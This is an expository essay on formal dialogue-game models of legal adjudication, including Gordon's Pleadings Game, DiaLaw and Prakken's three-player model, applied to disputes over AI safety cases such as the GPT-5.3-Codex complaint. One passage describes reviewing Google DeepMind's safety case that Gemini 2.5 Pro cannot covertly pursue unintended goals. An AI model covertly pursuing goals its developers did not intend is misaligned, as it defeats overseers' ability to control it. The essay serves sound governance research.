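# Formal models of adjudication dialogues, and what they say about deciding disputed AI safety cases

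## What an adjudication dialogue is

An adjudication dialogue is a dispute in which two adversaries argue before a neutral third party, the adjudicator, who supervises the argument and then decides the outcome. A lawsuit is the standard example. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law, a field that applies logic and computing to legal reasoning, have built formal models of such disputes. A formal model is a set of rules exact enough that anyone can work out which utterances a party may make next and who is currently winning. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) traces this work to papers published by Gordon in 1993 and by Hage, Leenes and Lodder in 1994. The work is based on the idea that the quality of a legal decision depends partly on how the court reached it.

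Disputes about AI safety can have the same structure. A developer says that a model is safe enough to release, a challenger disagrees, neither will yield, and someone else has to decide. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53, the Californian law that obliges large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the exchange. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards for models with that rating. The company replied that the safeguards apply only if a model can also operate independently over long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had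 no definitive test for such autonomy, only proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. California's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the law, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Persuasion and adjudication

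Most formal work on argument in dialogue has dealt with persuasion dialogues, in which two parties try to convince each other and no third party decides the outcome. In these models, each party has a set of commitments, which are the propositions it has publicly declared it holds. Commitments need not match beliefs. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty can be committed to his innocence throughout a trial.

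Let $t$ be the topic, for instance "this model is safe to release". Write $C_P(d)$ for the commitments of the proponent of $t$ after a dialogue $d$, and $C_O(d)$ for those of the opponent. In what Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, calls pure persuasion, commitments alone settle who has won when the dialogue ends:

- The proponent wins if and only if $t \in C_P(d)$ and $t \in C_O(d)$.
- The opponent wins if and only if $t \notin C_P(d)$ and $t \notin C_O(d)$.

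The proponent wins when the opponent concedes the disputed claim $t$, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. If the developer keeps asserting $t$ and the challenger keeps doubting it, neither wins. More evidence changes the outcome only if it leads one of them to concede or retract. The dispute may never end. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives an example in which one party claims $p$, the other asks why $p$, the first answers $q$, the other asks why $q$, and so on. A general proof that dialogues end is possible only if the parties must draw their premises from a fixed stock.

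In the persuasion model, the adversaries need to convince each other, but a court can convict a suspect who never admits guilt. Prakken therefore concludes that the model "leaves no room for an adjudicator". When there is an adjudicator, the adversaries need to convince the adjudicator instead.

Before deciding the dispute, the adjudicator also checks that the adversaries follow the procedure, rules on what evidence may count, decides who has to prove what, and ends the pleadings. In Prakken's 2008 model, each of these is an explicit move by a third player. Much of the Californian dispute would have depended on such rulings, which are separate from the question of what GPT-5.3-Codex can do. The adjudicator would have had to decide whether an ambiguous framework counts against the company that wrote it, whether proxy tests may serve as evidence about autonomy, and whether OpenAI had to prove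 that the autonomy was absent or the Midas Project had to prove that it was present.

### Safety cases

The fullest submission a developer can bring to a dispute of this kind is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a claim, for example that the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. It also has evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to establish the claim.

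The example comes from a sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), who add the starting presumption that the system counts as unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. They also object that AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument connecting the claim to the evidence. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, so a challenger who doubts that the tests bear on the claim has no stated reasoning to attack.

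In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator uses it to decide. This resembles adjudication, but the developer does not have to answer the reviewer, and nobody has to rule on their disagreements. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They compiled a list of "defeaters", reasons to doubt particular steps in the argument. The company clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Nobody was responsible for deciding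 which objections succeeded, and the reviewers could not establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

### Defeasible arguments

A safety case is a defeasible argument. Unlike a deductive proof, it supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so further information can overturn it even if every premise remains true. Prakken illustrates this with Paul and Olga, who disagree about a car.

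Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but argues that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. Her argument is a rebuttal, a counterargument for the opposite conclusion. Paul agrees that the newspapers reported this but replies that they are unreliable about technology. His reply is an undercutter, which attacks the link from Olga's premise to her conclusion without disputing the premise or giving a new reason to think the car is safe. Olga could instead have attacked Paul's premise that the car has an airbag, for example with a garage bill showing that a previous owner had it removed.

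Rebuttals and undercutters are easy to confuse in a real dispute. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from the automation of AI research was very low. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had come in since the release of the model in question, Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations. METR therefore undercut Anthropic's argument but did not rebut it. A regulator who heard only that METR had found the argument inadequate might well have thought METR was calling the model dangerous.

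In the logic that Prakken uses, argument $A$ defeats argument $B$ if $A$ attacks $B$ and is not worse than $B$. Two arguments for opposite conclusions therefore defeat each other if they are equally strong, or if nobody knows which is stronger. A priority argument breaks such a tie by giving a reason to rank one above the other. Each argument is then justified if it wins, overruled if it loses, or defensible if it is part of a conflict that nothing available can resolve.

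Paul and Olga's quarrel can produce all three. After Paul's remark about newspapers, which nobody answers, Olga's newspaper argument is overruled. Paul's airbag argument has lost its only attacker and is justified. Olga then tries again: the car is not safe because its top speed is very high. If there is no way to say whether the airbag or the top speed matters more, these two arguments defeat each other and both are defensible. Now suppose that Olga adds crash statistics showing that top speed matters more. With that priority argument her case becomes justified and Paul's overruled, although nobody has withdrawn a word about the airbag. (In Prakken's version Paul gives up before it comes to this.)

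A verdict of "defensible" is awkward for a regulator, who must either allow a model's release or block it. In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) show formally how placing a burden of persuasion on one side can resolve conflicts between arguments that would otherwise stay undecided. The side with the burden loses if the evidence is balanced.

### The parts of a dialogue game

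The logic of defeat determines which arguments win, given a fixed body of information. In a dispute, the parties choose what information to supply and when. A dialogue game is a formal system that governs this exchange. Its parts, described below, follow the general definition in Prakken's chapter.

| Part | What it settles | In the car dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Topic language and its logic | What the parties can argue about, and what counts as an argument | "The car is safe", with defeasible arguments for and against |
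| Communication language | The kinds of utterance | Claim, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract |
| Protocol | Which utterances a party may make at each point | Olga may answer a claim by asking why |
| Effect rules | How an utterance changes the parties' commitments | Conceding the airbag commits Olga to it |
| Turn-taking | Who speaks next | Olga may concede and counterclaim in the same turn |
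| Termination | When the dialogue is over | In pure persuasion, when Paul retracts |
| Outcome rules | Who has won | Olga |

The protocol assigns to each dialogue $d$ a set $Pr(d)$ of permitted next moves, and the dialogue has terminated when $Pr(d) = \emptyset$. Turn-taking and termination are parts of the protocol, but stating them separately helps because an adjudicator may control both.

The effect rules can favour one side. Under the usual rules, a party becomes committed to any proposition he claims or concedes, and at least to the reasons he gives, until he retracts them. Asking why adds no commitments. A challenger can therefore question every line of a safety case without becoming committed to anything, while the developer takes on new commitments with each answer. Other rules favour the developer. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, as Prakken's 2006 review explains, a claim commits the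 hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it, on the principle that silence implies consent. Under that rule, a challenger who overlooked one sentence in a long safety case would be committed to it.

Outcome rules apply to each topic separately, so a party can win on one topic and lose on another. A party can also oppose a topic by doubting it, without believing its negation. Both points apply to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns a later report, from August 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, so that proposition needed no adjudication. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which was enough to make it an opponent of the proposition that they were still below it.

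A dialogue game defines which moves are legal but leaves strategy to the players. A procedure that seems fair as written may therefore reward a player who stalls or withholds an inconvenient argument.

### What the evidence can show

Prakken gives formal models of adjudication two purposes. The analytical purpose is to understand how procedures differ and how they relate to logic. The normative purpose is to state properties that would make a procedure fair or effective, then check whether a given procedure has them. Such a check shows what follows from the rules as written, but not whether judges or regulators behave that way. Some researchers have approached that question by reconstructing actual lawsuits inside a model. A reconstruction can show that the model cannot represent something a court did. A successful reconstruction is weaker evidence for the model, because whoever does it usually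 knows the verdict beforehand.

A theorem about disputes applies to every dispute that meets its assumptions, including those that haven't happened yet. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) studies a game in which two players hold private arguments and reveal them turn by turn, and proves that the players' strategic problem is NP-complete. This means that an efficient general method for solving it could be used to efficiently solve every problem in NP, a large class that includes many notoriously hard problems. The theorem applies to a regulator's hearing only to the extent that the hearing resembles the game, which has its own rules, such as that a player who passes loses.

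Experiments measure what arguers and judges do under conditions the experimenter chose. Observed practice, such as METR's reviews or the complaint against OpenAI, has the right subject matter and real stakes. But there are few cases, and a disagreement that ends without a ruling doesn't show how well an adjudicator would have decided it.

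## Early legal dialogue games and the powers of their referees

Before deciding a case, a Dutch civil court allocates the burden of proof, checks that each claim has enough facts behind it, adds law and common knowledge that the parties left out, rules on which evidence is admissible, and weighs the evidence that remains. *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (Leenes, 2001) sets out these tasks and compares them with the dialogue games that researchers in AI and law had built by then. Some of those games have no third party, and in the others the third party can do much less than a court.

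### The Pleadings Game

Pleadings are the statements that the parties to a lawsuit exchange before trial. Gordon (1993), in *The Pleadings Game*, models them as a game between a plaintiff and a defendant. The purpose is to find out exactly what the two disagree about, so that a court has to decide only that. There are four moves:

- **Concede** a statement the opponent has made.
- **Deny** it, which obliges the opponent to support it. A party who denies a claim does not thereby assert the opposite.
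- **Defend** a claim with an argument, or attack the opponent's argument with a counterargument.
- **Declare** a rule, such as a formal version of a section of a statute. The opponent can then deny that the rule has "backing", meaning that it correctly represents the law.

A computer program can supervise this dialogue as a mediator with no discretion. It records what each party has conceded, denied or left open, and checks every move against the rules. For example, a party may not contradict itself or deny what plainly follows from its own claims. Gordon kept the program's inferences simple, so that the parties do the hard work of finding arguments.

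In Gordon's example, two lenders, Smith and Jones, have each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, which secures both loans. Miller has defaulted, and the lenders disagree about who gets paid first when the ship is sold. The answer depends partly on whether Smith "perfected" his security interest, which roughly means taking the steps needed to make it effective.

Smith claims that he did, and Jones denies it. Smith cites a section of the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law, under which a lender can perfect an interest in goods by taking possession of them. He says he has the ship. Jones denies both that Smith has it and that a ship counts as goods. Jones also offers the rebuttal that, under the Ship Mortgage Act (whose contents Gordon made up for the example), a lender must file a financing statement, and Smith has not filed one. Smith denies both points and argues that the Commercial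 Code would prevail anyway because it is newer. Jones replies that the Ship Mortgage Act is federal law, and that higher law prevails over newer law. Smith concedes this.

No relevant statement now remains to be answered, so the game is over. The program lists six claims still at issue, including the main one, and they come down to four questions. Does Smith have possession of the ship ($P$)? Are ships goods ($G$)? Does the Ship Mortgage Act require filing ($R$)? Did Smith file ($F$)? On the arguments in the record, Smith's interest is perfected if and only if

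$$P \wedge G \wedge (F \vee \neg R).$$

The question of which law prevails has disappeared, because Smith gave it up.

If the parties finish with nothing at issue, one of them is entitled to summary judgment, a judgment without a trial. The plaintiff gets it if the main claim follows from what the parties have accepted, and the defendant gets it if the claim does not follow. A plaintiff can therefore lose without anyone showing that the claim is false. This means the choice of plaintiff would matter a great deal in a safety dispute. If the parties had accepted too little to establish either claim, a developer who had to establish "this model is safe" would lose, and so would a challenger who had to establish "this model breaks the law".

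Smith and Jones still disagree, so their game is a draw and they go to trial. For this stage Gordon designed a separate Trial Game, in which the court decides the issues that the pleadings left open. He did not want the judge to decide a drawn case as she pleased, so the record of the pleadings restricts her. In this case she could answer the four questions either way, but she could not find for Smith on the ground that the Commercial Code is newer.

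This division of labour would have helped with the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The pleadings would have narrowed the dispute to what OpenAI's framework required and how autonomous the model was. OpenAI would have needed to win on both issues to show that the safeguards did not apply. A regulator with that record would have known exactly what to investigate.

But the game allows only one answer to each statement, and a party can never retract a claim. Gordon gives the one-answer limit as one reason neither player can keep the game going forever; the other is that either player can end it by conceding or denying everything still open. The limits on answers and retractions also force each party to give its best argument the first time. That may be tolerable when the facts lie in the past, as they do with a loan. But evaluators of an AI model often get new results during the argument, and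 under these rules a developer who claimed in March that its model lacked some ability could not withdraw the claim in June.

### An arbiter for deadlocks

In Hage, Leenes and Lodder's model, the parties instead call in an arbiter to break a deadlock. The arbiter may decide a claim only if no winning strategy exists for it. A winning strategy is a way of arguing that succeeds whatever the other side says.

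Suppose a lender says that a borrower owes her $10,000. He asks why. She answers that she lent him the money and that borrowers must repay what they borrow. He accepts the rule and agrees that he received the money, but says it was a gift. She repeats that it was a loan. Neither has conceded anything that commits them to the other's account, so they are stuck. The arbiter may now rule on the sentence "the money was a loan". If the arbiter accepts it, the debt follows from the rule the borrower has already accepted. If the borrower had conceded earlier that the money was a loan, the lender could have held him to it, and the arbiter would have had no power to intervene.

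Hage, Leenes and Lodder use this power to define a hard case as one in which the arbiter decides a sentence. Lawyers usually call a case hard when the law gives no clear answer, but under this definition it depends on what the parties did. If the borrower loses patience and pays, the case was easy, even though the evidence is the same. A weak safety case that nobody challenges is also easy. A regulator who looked for doubtful models among the cases the arbiter decided would therefore mostly find the models with determined critics.

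### Can a procedure settle whether a system is dangerous?

Hage, Leenes and Lodder base the definition on a bolder thesis, that whether a legal conclusion is true depends on the reasoning that led to it. In critical cases, they hold, that reasoning is an adversarial procedure, and the course of the argument determines whether the conclusion is true.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In *pure* procedural justice, there is no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets. The other two kinds have an independent standard, which the procedure is sure to meet in *perfect* procedural justice but can miss in *imperfect* procedural justice. Rawls's example of an imperfect procedure was a criminal trial, which can convict an innocent person.

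Leenes places Dutch civil procedure in the pure class, with good reason, because the decision cannot be worked out before the lawsuit. A court may decline to apply a legal rule, even when a case satisfies all its conditions, if applying it would defeat the rule's purpose. It may also apply a rule by analogy to a case that does not satisfy the conditions. And a party can win only with arguments it actually made. Gordon reached the opposite view about his own game, concluding that fair rules of discourse can achieve only imperfect justice.

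The thesis is plausible for a conclusion such as "Smith has priority over Jones", since priority is a legal status that a court can confer. It fails for "this model can help a novice build a weapon", because a ruling doesn't change what the model can do.

In one Dutch case, for example, a man left clippings from his yew tree where a neighbour's horse could reach them, and the horse ate them and died. According to Leenes, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the danger of yew to horses was not a well-known fact, so the man had no duty to put the clippings elsewhere. The ruling settled the man's legal obligations but did not change the fact that yew is poisonous to horses.

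A purely procedural court can even be bound by claims it knows to be false, because under the Dutch principle of party autonomy it must accept whatever both parties accept. In a commercial dispute this does limited damage, because the parties mostly bear the consequences of their own mistakes. But if a developer and a challenger agreed on a false claim about a dangerous model, they would put other people at risk. A regulator therefore has reason to reject this principle, at least for facts about danger.

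Part of the thesis does hold in safety disputes. There may be no answer to whether a one-in-ten-million annual chance of catastrophe is *acceptable*, or whether a developer may release its model today, until someone with authority gives one. For those questions, there may be no standard for a right answer beyond a fair procedure, but that isn't true of the size of the chance.

### DiaLaw, a game without an arbiter

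*DiaLaw* (Lodder and Herczog, 1995) formalises the theory of Hage, Leenes and Lodder as a dialogue between two people. A player may claim a sentence, question it, accept it or withdraw it. The game has no arbiter and, as in pure persuasion, ends only when one player gives way on the original thesis.

In a later paper, also titled *DiaLaw*, Lodder (1999) runs the game on a dispute about sickness benefit. Player A claims that John should not get any because he is lazy. B accepts that John is lazy but asks why lazy people should go without benefit. A has no answer and withdraws the rule. A then cites a statute under which people who are fit for work get no benefit, and says he saw John gardening. B cites a ruling that fitness means fitness for *suitable* work, and adds that gardening is not suitable work for John because he is a university lecturer. A gives up, and the game ends.

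A could have kept asking why instead of giving up. Leenes points out that DiaLaw lets a player question even a sentence he is already committed to. A company that profits from each month of delay could use this rule to prolong a dispute.

Lodder's dialogue game has no arbiter because, for Lodder, only agreement between the participants can justify a statement, not any standard outside the dialogue. People who need to settle a dispute without agreement must turn to an independent third party, such as a judge, whose decision they agree in advance to respect. The loser then obeys the verdict, generally without thinking it justified. A regulator could accept this account of rulings. Its decision would settle whether an AI model is released or withheld, but the losing side may well still think the decision wrong.

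A two-player game also leaves procedural questions to the players. Another of Lodder's papers, *Dialogical Argumentation* (1998), uses a case in which police searched a man called Tyrell at a football game and found marijuana. They had no grounds to suspect him, but his probation required him to submit to a search at any time. The officer who searched him did not know this. In Lodder's sample dialogue, Bert says that the search was illegal, Ernie mentions the probation condition, and Bert immediately agrees that the search was allowed. Before admitting the evidence, a judge would normally decide whether a condition unknown to the officer can make a search legal, but in this game the answer depends on how easily Bert gives in.

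### The Toulmin Dialogue Game and its referee

*A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games* (Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng, 2000) describes the Toulmin Dialogue Game, which does have a third party. It is named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into parts with different roles. The *data* are the facts that support a claim, the *warrant* is the rule that leads from the data to the claim, and the *backing* is the authority for the warrant. A player can ask for each part separately, so "why?" and "what's your authority for that?" are different moves.

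In their worked example, A claims that Alice should inherit John's money. A first argues that this seems only fair, but has no authority for the rule that fairness decides inheritance, and withdraws it. A then argues that Alice is John's next of kin because they married a month ago, and cites a statute. B accepts all of this but replies that Alice murdered John, and that under case law nobody may profit from a crime. A asks how B knows about the murder, and B says it was in the *Times*. A then concedes that Alice should not inherit any of the money.

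The referee has three moves:

| Move | When the referee makes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Current claim | A claim is still open | Gives the turn to the player who has not accepted it |
| Rebut? | A player has accepted $D$ and "if $D$ then $C$", but not $C$ | Invites that player to rebut $C$; a player who does not must accept it |
| End | No claims are open | Ends the dialogue |

The second move brings the murder into the dispute. B has accepted that Alice is next of kin and that the next of kin inherits, so the referee invites B to say why she should nevertheless not inherit. The invitation prevents a party from granting every premise and then ignoring the conclusion, as it might well do in an exchange of public statements. But in Leenes's account of the game, the state of the dialogue determines which move the referee makes. The referee does not assign burdens of proof or weigh evidence,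 so nobody considers whether a newspaper story is enough to establish a murder.

Players also cannot dispute an authority. Once a player supplies backing for a warrant, the opponent is committed to the warrant. Lodder asks, "What if the backing is false?" Bench-Capon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that players who disagree about which of two rules takes priority must rely on each other's goodwill. Under these rules, a developer could cite its own safety framework as the authority for a warrant, and the challenger would have to accept the warrant.

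Nicholas Rescher's earlier *Dialectics* (1977) gives the third party a larger role. It revived the formal disputation, in which a proponent defends a thesis against an opponent and a "determiner" judges the contest. The decision depends on burden of proof, presumption and plausibility, so the determiner has to judge how believable the claims are, which neither Gordon's program nor the Toulmin referee does. But Rescher's formal notation has moves only for the proponent and the opponent, and no rules say when or how the determiner should judge plausibility.

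### What Leenes found missing

In 2001 Leenes, who had helped devise the arbiter of the hard-cases model, tested DiaLaw, the Toulmin Dialogue Game and the Pleadings Game against the Dutch civil summons procedure, focusing on the burden of proof. In that procedure the parties argue almost entirely in writing, and the court leaves fact-finding to them.

All three games tie that burden to commitment, so a player can be required to prove only what they have said. Dutch judges have more freedom. If a plaintiff claims $p$ and the defendant merely doubts it, the judge may order the defendant to prove $\neg p$. None of the games can represent that order, because the defendant is not committed to $\neg p$.

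Leenes illustrates the need for it with a Californian case of 1948. Two hunters fired at a grouse and one of them hit a third hunter, Summers, in the face. Ordinarily Summers would have to prove whose shot it was, which he may be unable to do. Under the corresponding Dutch provision, he needs to show only that one or the other hit him, and each shooter must then prove that it wasn't his shot. Dutch law also lets a judge shift the burden when reasonableness calls for it, for instance because a doctor can show that he took care much more easily than a patient can show that the doctor didn't. An AI developer's position is a lot like the doctor's, because it holds the training records and the internal test results. In a medical case of 1987, the Dutch Supreme Court left the burden on the patient but required the doctor to supply enough facts to support his denial, so that the patient had something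 to argue with.

Contradicting an opponent also carries a heavier burden of proof in the games than in court. In DiaLaw, if Ernie answers Bert's claim by claiming the opposite, Ernie has to prove the opposite as soon as Bert questions it. The Dutch Supreme Court, however, ruled in 1992 that a defendant who puts forward facts to cast doubt on the plaintiff's facts does not automatically have to prove them. Under DiaLaw's rule, someone who challenges a safety case by saying "your test missed this failure" takes on a burden of proof that she could have avoided by repeatedly asking "why?", although the specific objection is far more useful to a regulator.

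The games also model silence poorly. In Dutch procedure, facts that nobody contests count as true, but a party can still challenge them later. The Pleadings Game and the Toulmin game make a player accept or dispute each statement, and DiaLaw has no provisional acceptance either. Well-known facts cause another difficulty. A party can rely on one without proving it, and whoever doubts it must prove the contrary, but somebody must first decide which facts are well known, and in the yew case that decision determined the outcome.

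Leenes's evidence comes from one procedure in one country, and he notes that it differs considerably from procedure in common-law countries. This limitation hardly weakens his criticism, because one real procedure is enough to show that a general model of legal dialogue leaves something out.

Leenes suggests two remedies. One is a catalogue that a program could consult to find who normally has to prove what under each provision of the Dutch Civil Code. The presumption of unsafety that Buhl and colleagues propose could be an entry in a similar catalogue for safety cases. But a catalogue supplies only defaults, which a judge may depart from when they would be unreasonable. The other remedy is to give the referee a larger role, with the power to allocate burdens of proof during the dispute, for which he points to work Prakken had begun on modelling the judge.

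## Prakken's three-player model, rule by rule

Leenes's second remedy, a referee who can allocate burdens of proof during the dispute, is central to Prakken's 2008 model. The model is a dialogue game between a plaintiff, a defendant and an adjudicator. In the pleadings phase, the plaintiff and defendant argue, and after each of their turns the adjudicator may rule on what they have just said. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator moves, and decides the case by adding arguments to the record or by leaving the record as it stands. Prakken invented the procedure, using some elements from Dutch civil law, and wanted it to be fairly typical without being too complicated.

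### Moves and replies

A move consists of a number, a player, a speech act and a target, which is the earlier move it replies to. Every reply has exactly one target, so a dispute forms a tree as well as a sequence. Each reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it. In the table, $\varphi$ is any statement and $-\varphi$ is its opposite.

| Speech act | Who may use it | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
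|---|---|---|---|
| claim $\varphi$ | Adversaries | why $\varphi$; illegal | concede $\varphi$ |
| why $\varphi$ | Adversaries | argue $A$, where $A$ concludes $\varphi$; why $-\varphi$; burden($-\varphi$, the player who asked); illegal | retract $\varphi$ |
| argue $A$ | All three | why $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a premise of $A$; argue $B$; illegal | concede $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a premise or the conclusion of $A$ |
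| concede $\varphi$ | Adversaries | illegal | None |
| retract $\varphi$ | Adversaries | illegal | None |
| burden($\varphi$, $p$) | Adjudicator | None | None |
| illegal $m$ | Adjudicator | None | None |
| terminate | Adjudicator | None | None |
| pass | All three | None | None |

A player says "why $\varphi$" to dispute $\varphi$ and ask for support. The other side can give an argument for $\varphi$ or reply "why $-\varphi$", which asks the challenger to prove that $\varphi$ is false. "Burden($\varphi$, $p$)" means that player $p$ has the burden of production for $\varphi$, the duty to offer some evidence for it. A pass ends a player's turn.

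"Illegal $m$" means that move $m$ breaks the rules of the legal procedure, such as a deadline for submitting evidence. The game still allows such a move, so a player can submit evidence late, and the adjudicator then has to deal with it. A player cannot make a move that breaks the rules of the game itself.

### Who is winning

The reply structure comes from a two-player framework that Prakken (2005) set out in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*. In that framework every attacking move, and the opening move, is either in or out at each stage:

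- A move is in if it is surrendered, or if every attacking reply to it is out.
- Otherwise it is out.

The definition is recursive, so the calculation can start from the ends of the tree. A move without replies has no attackers, so it is in. Any move it attacks is therefore out, unless someone has surrendered to that move. Repeating this step gives the status of each earlier move, back to the first. The plaintiff is the current winner if the first move is in, and the defendant is if it is out.

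A claim or a question is surrendered once it has any surrendering reply, but an argument is surrendered only if the other side concedes its conclusion. Without this exception, Olga would have lost her quarrel with Paul about the car as soon as she agreed that it had an airbag.

That quarrel shows how the calculation works. Olga's last argument was that the car is unsafe because its top speed is very high. Nobody answered it, so it is in. It attacks Paul's airbag argument, which is therefore out. The airbag argument was his only answer to Olga's question "why is your car safe?", so the question is in and his claim is out. Olga is winning even though her earlier argument from the newspapers failed, because she needs only one successful attack.

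Paul has not conceded that the car is unsafe, so in pure persuasion nobody would have won yet. Prakken wanted a result that does not depend on anyone conceding, because otherwise a player can avoid defeat by arguing until the opponent is too tired to continue. He proves that there is exactly one way to label the moves of any finite dialogue in or out. An endless chain in which each move attacks the one before can be labelled in two ways, with either all the odd-numbered moves in or all the even-numbered moves in.

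### The rules for replies

The first seven rules apply to ordinary argument between the adversaries.

- R1: Only a player whose turn it is may move.
- R2: A reply must be of a kind that the table allows for its target.
- R3: Players may not reply to their own moves.
- R4: Nobody may give the same reply to the same target twice.
- R5: After a surrender, nobody may make the attack that the surrender gave up. For example, a defendant who has conceded a premise of an argument can no longer question that premise there.
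- R6: The dispute opens with a claim or an argument.
- R7: An argument that replies to another argument must defeat it, or else be a priority argument that stops it from defeating its own target. A player who has the burden of persuasion on a point may not use the same argument twice in one branch of the tree.

These rules let a player give more than one answer and answer later. A party can give two arguments for the same claim, or return to an old question with a new argument. This removes a serious drawback of Gordon's Pleadings Game. In Prakken's model, a developer whose first argument fails because of new test results can retract a premise and offer a different argument.

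The same freedom lets players pad the dialogue. Prakken also defines a stricter version, in which an attack is legal only if it changes who is winning, and a player keeps the turn only until he takes the lead. The strict version would keep a conversation focused, but it prevents a party from making several independent attacks at once, as a written objection to a long safety case normally would. The adjudication model uses the liberal version.

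Neither version stops a player from questioning the premises of every new argument. In the three-player model, the adjudicator can stop this by ending the pleadings or by telling the questioner to prove the opposite.

### The adjudicator's powers

Seven further rules say what the adjudicator may and must do.

- R8: Only the adjudicator may make *burden*, *illegal* and *terminate* moves. During the pleadings the adjudicator may make only these moves and *pass*, and during the decision phase only *argue* and *terminate*.
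- R9: A ruling during the pleadings must reply to a move from the turn that has just ended, unless R10 applies.
- R10: If one adversary has answered "why $\varphi$" with "why $-\varphi$", the adjudicator must either rule the second question illegal or reply to one of the two questions with a burden ruling.
- R11: A burden ruling puts the burden on the player who asked the question it replies to.
- R12: Nobody may reply any further to a move that has received an *illegal* or *burden* ruling.
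- R13: After the first *terminate*, the adversaries may not move. After the second, nobody may.
- R14: If the current winner can no longer become the loser, the adjudicator may only terminate.

Suppose that the plaintiff argues "$p$ since $q$" and the defendant asks "why $q$?" If the adjudicator says nothing, the plaintiff is losing and has to support $q$, because by default whoever makes a statement must support it. But the adjudicator may reply to the question with burden($\neg q$, defendant). The defendant's question is then out, and she is losing. To recover, she can argue for $\neg q$ or attack the plaintiff's argument in some other way, but she can no longer just doubt $q$.

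Leenes had complained that no existing game could represent this order from the court. In the case of the hunter Summers, each shooter could ask why anyone should think he fired the shot that hit Summers, and the court could tell him to prove that he had not.

R10 prevents the adjudicator from avoiding the issue of who must produce evidence once both sides have raised it. In the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project might argue that OpenAI broke the law because the model can operate independently over long periods. If OpenAI asks why anyone should think it can, and the Midas Project asks why anyone should think it can't, the adjudicator must either rule the second question out of order or tell one side to produce evidence.

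### Rulings are final

The table lists no replies to a *burden* or *illegal* move, and R12 closes the move that received the ruling. The adversaries therefore cannot contest a ruling within the dispute. Prakken considers and rejects letting them attack rulings, because a procedural decision is supposed to settle the matter. A party may still be able to appeal, but an appeal is a new dialogue.

The adjudicator is also bound by R9, which allows rulings only on the latest turn, so any evidence the adjudicator does not rule on at that point becomes permanently admissible. If a developer's test turned out three turns later to have been contaminated, the adjudicator could not strike out the result. The adjudicator would have to wait until the decision phase to argue that the test does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

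R14 binds the adjudicator to any settlement. The current winner becomes permanent only if the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff retracts it. The adjudicator must then end the dispute without changing the outcome. If a developer, as plaintiff, claims that its model is safe and the challenger concedes this after a private deal, a regulator following R14 must declare the developer the winner, whatever the evidence in the record.

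This is another instance of the principle of party autonomy. In the model, the adjudicator can limit this autonomy by ruling a concession illegal. A regulator could adopt a procedural rule that the parties may not settle questions of public danger without its approval.

The adjudicator otherwise has narrow powers during the pleadings, and under R8 cannot ask the parties questions or suggest arguments. A regulator who noticed that nobody had mentioned an obvious test would have to wait for the decision phase, when the parties can no longer answer.

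### Whose turn it is

Five rules govern the order of play.

- T1: The plaintiff starts.
- T2: During the pleadings the turn changes only after a *pass*.
- T3: After an adversary passes, it is the adjudicator's turn.
- T4: After the adjudicator passes, it is the current loser's turn.
- T5: During the decision phase it is always the adjudicator's turn.

T4 gives the turn to the player who needs it, but no rule guarantees the losing player a reply, because the adjudicator can end the pleadings instead of passing the turn. The rules even allow the adjudicator to do this right after the plaintiff's opening claim, when the plaintiff is ahead and the defendant has not yet spoken, though Prakken remarks that this would not make much sense. A regulator who adopted the model would need to add a right of reply.

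### The decision phase

Once the pleadings are over, the adjudicator goes through the arguments and has these options:

- Attack a premise that neither side disputed, by arguing that it is false.
- Undercut an argument that would not support its conclusion even if nobody opposed it.
- Add a counterargument that the adversaries overlooked.
- Rank two conflicting arguments with a priority argument.
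- Stay silent, which accepts whatever is currently in.

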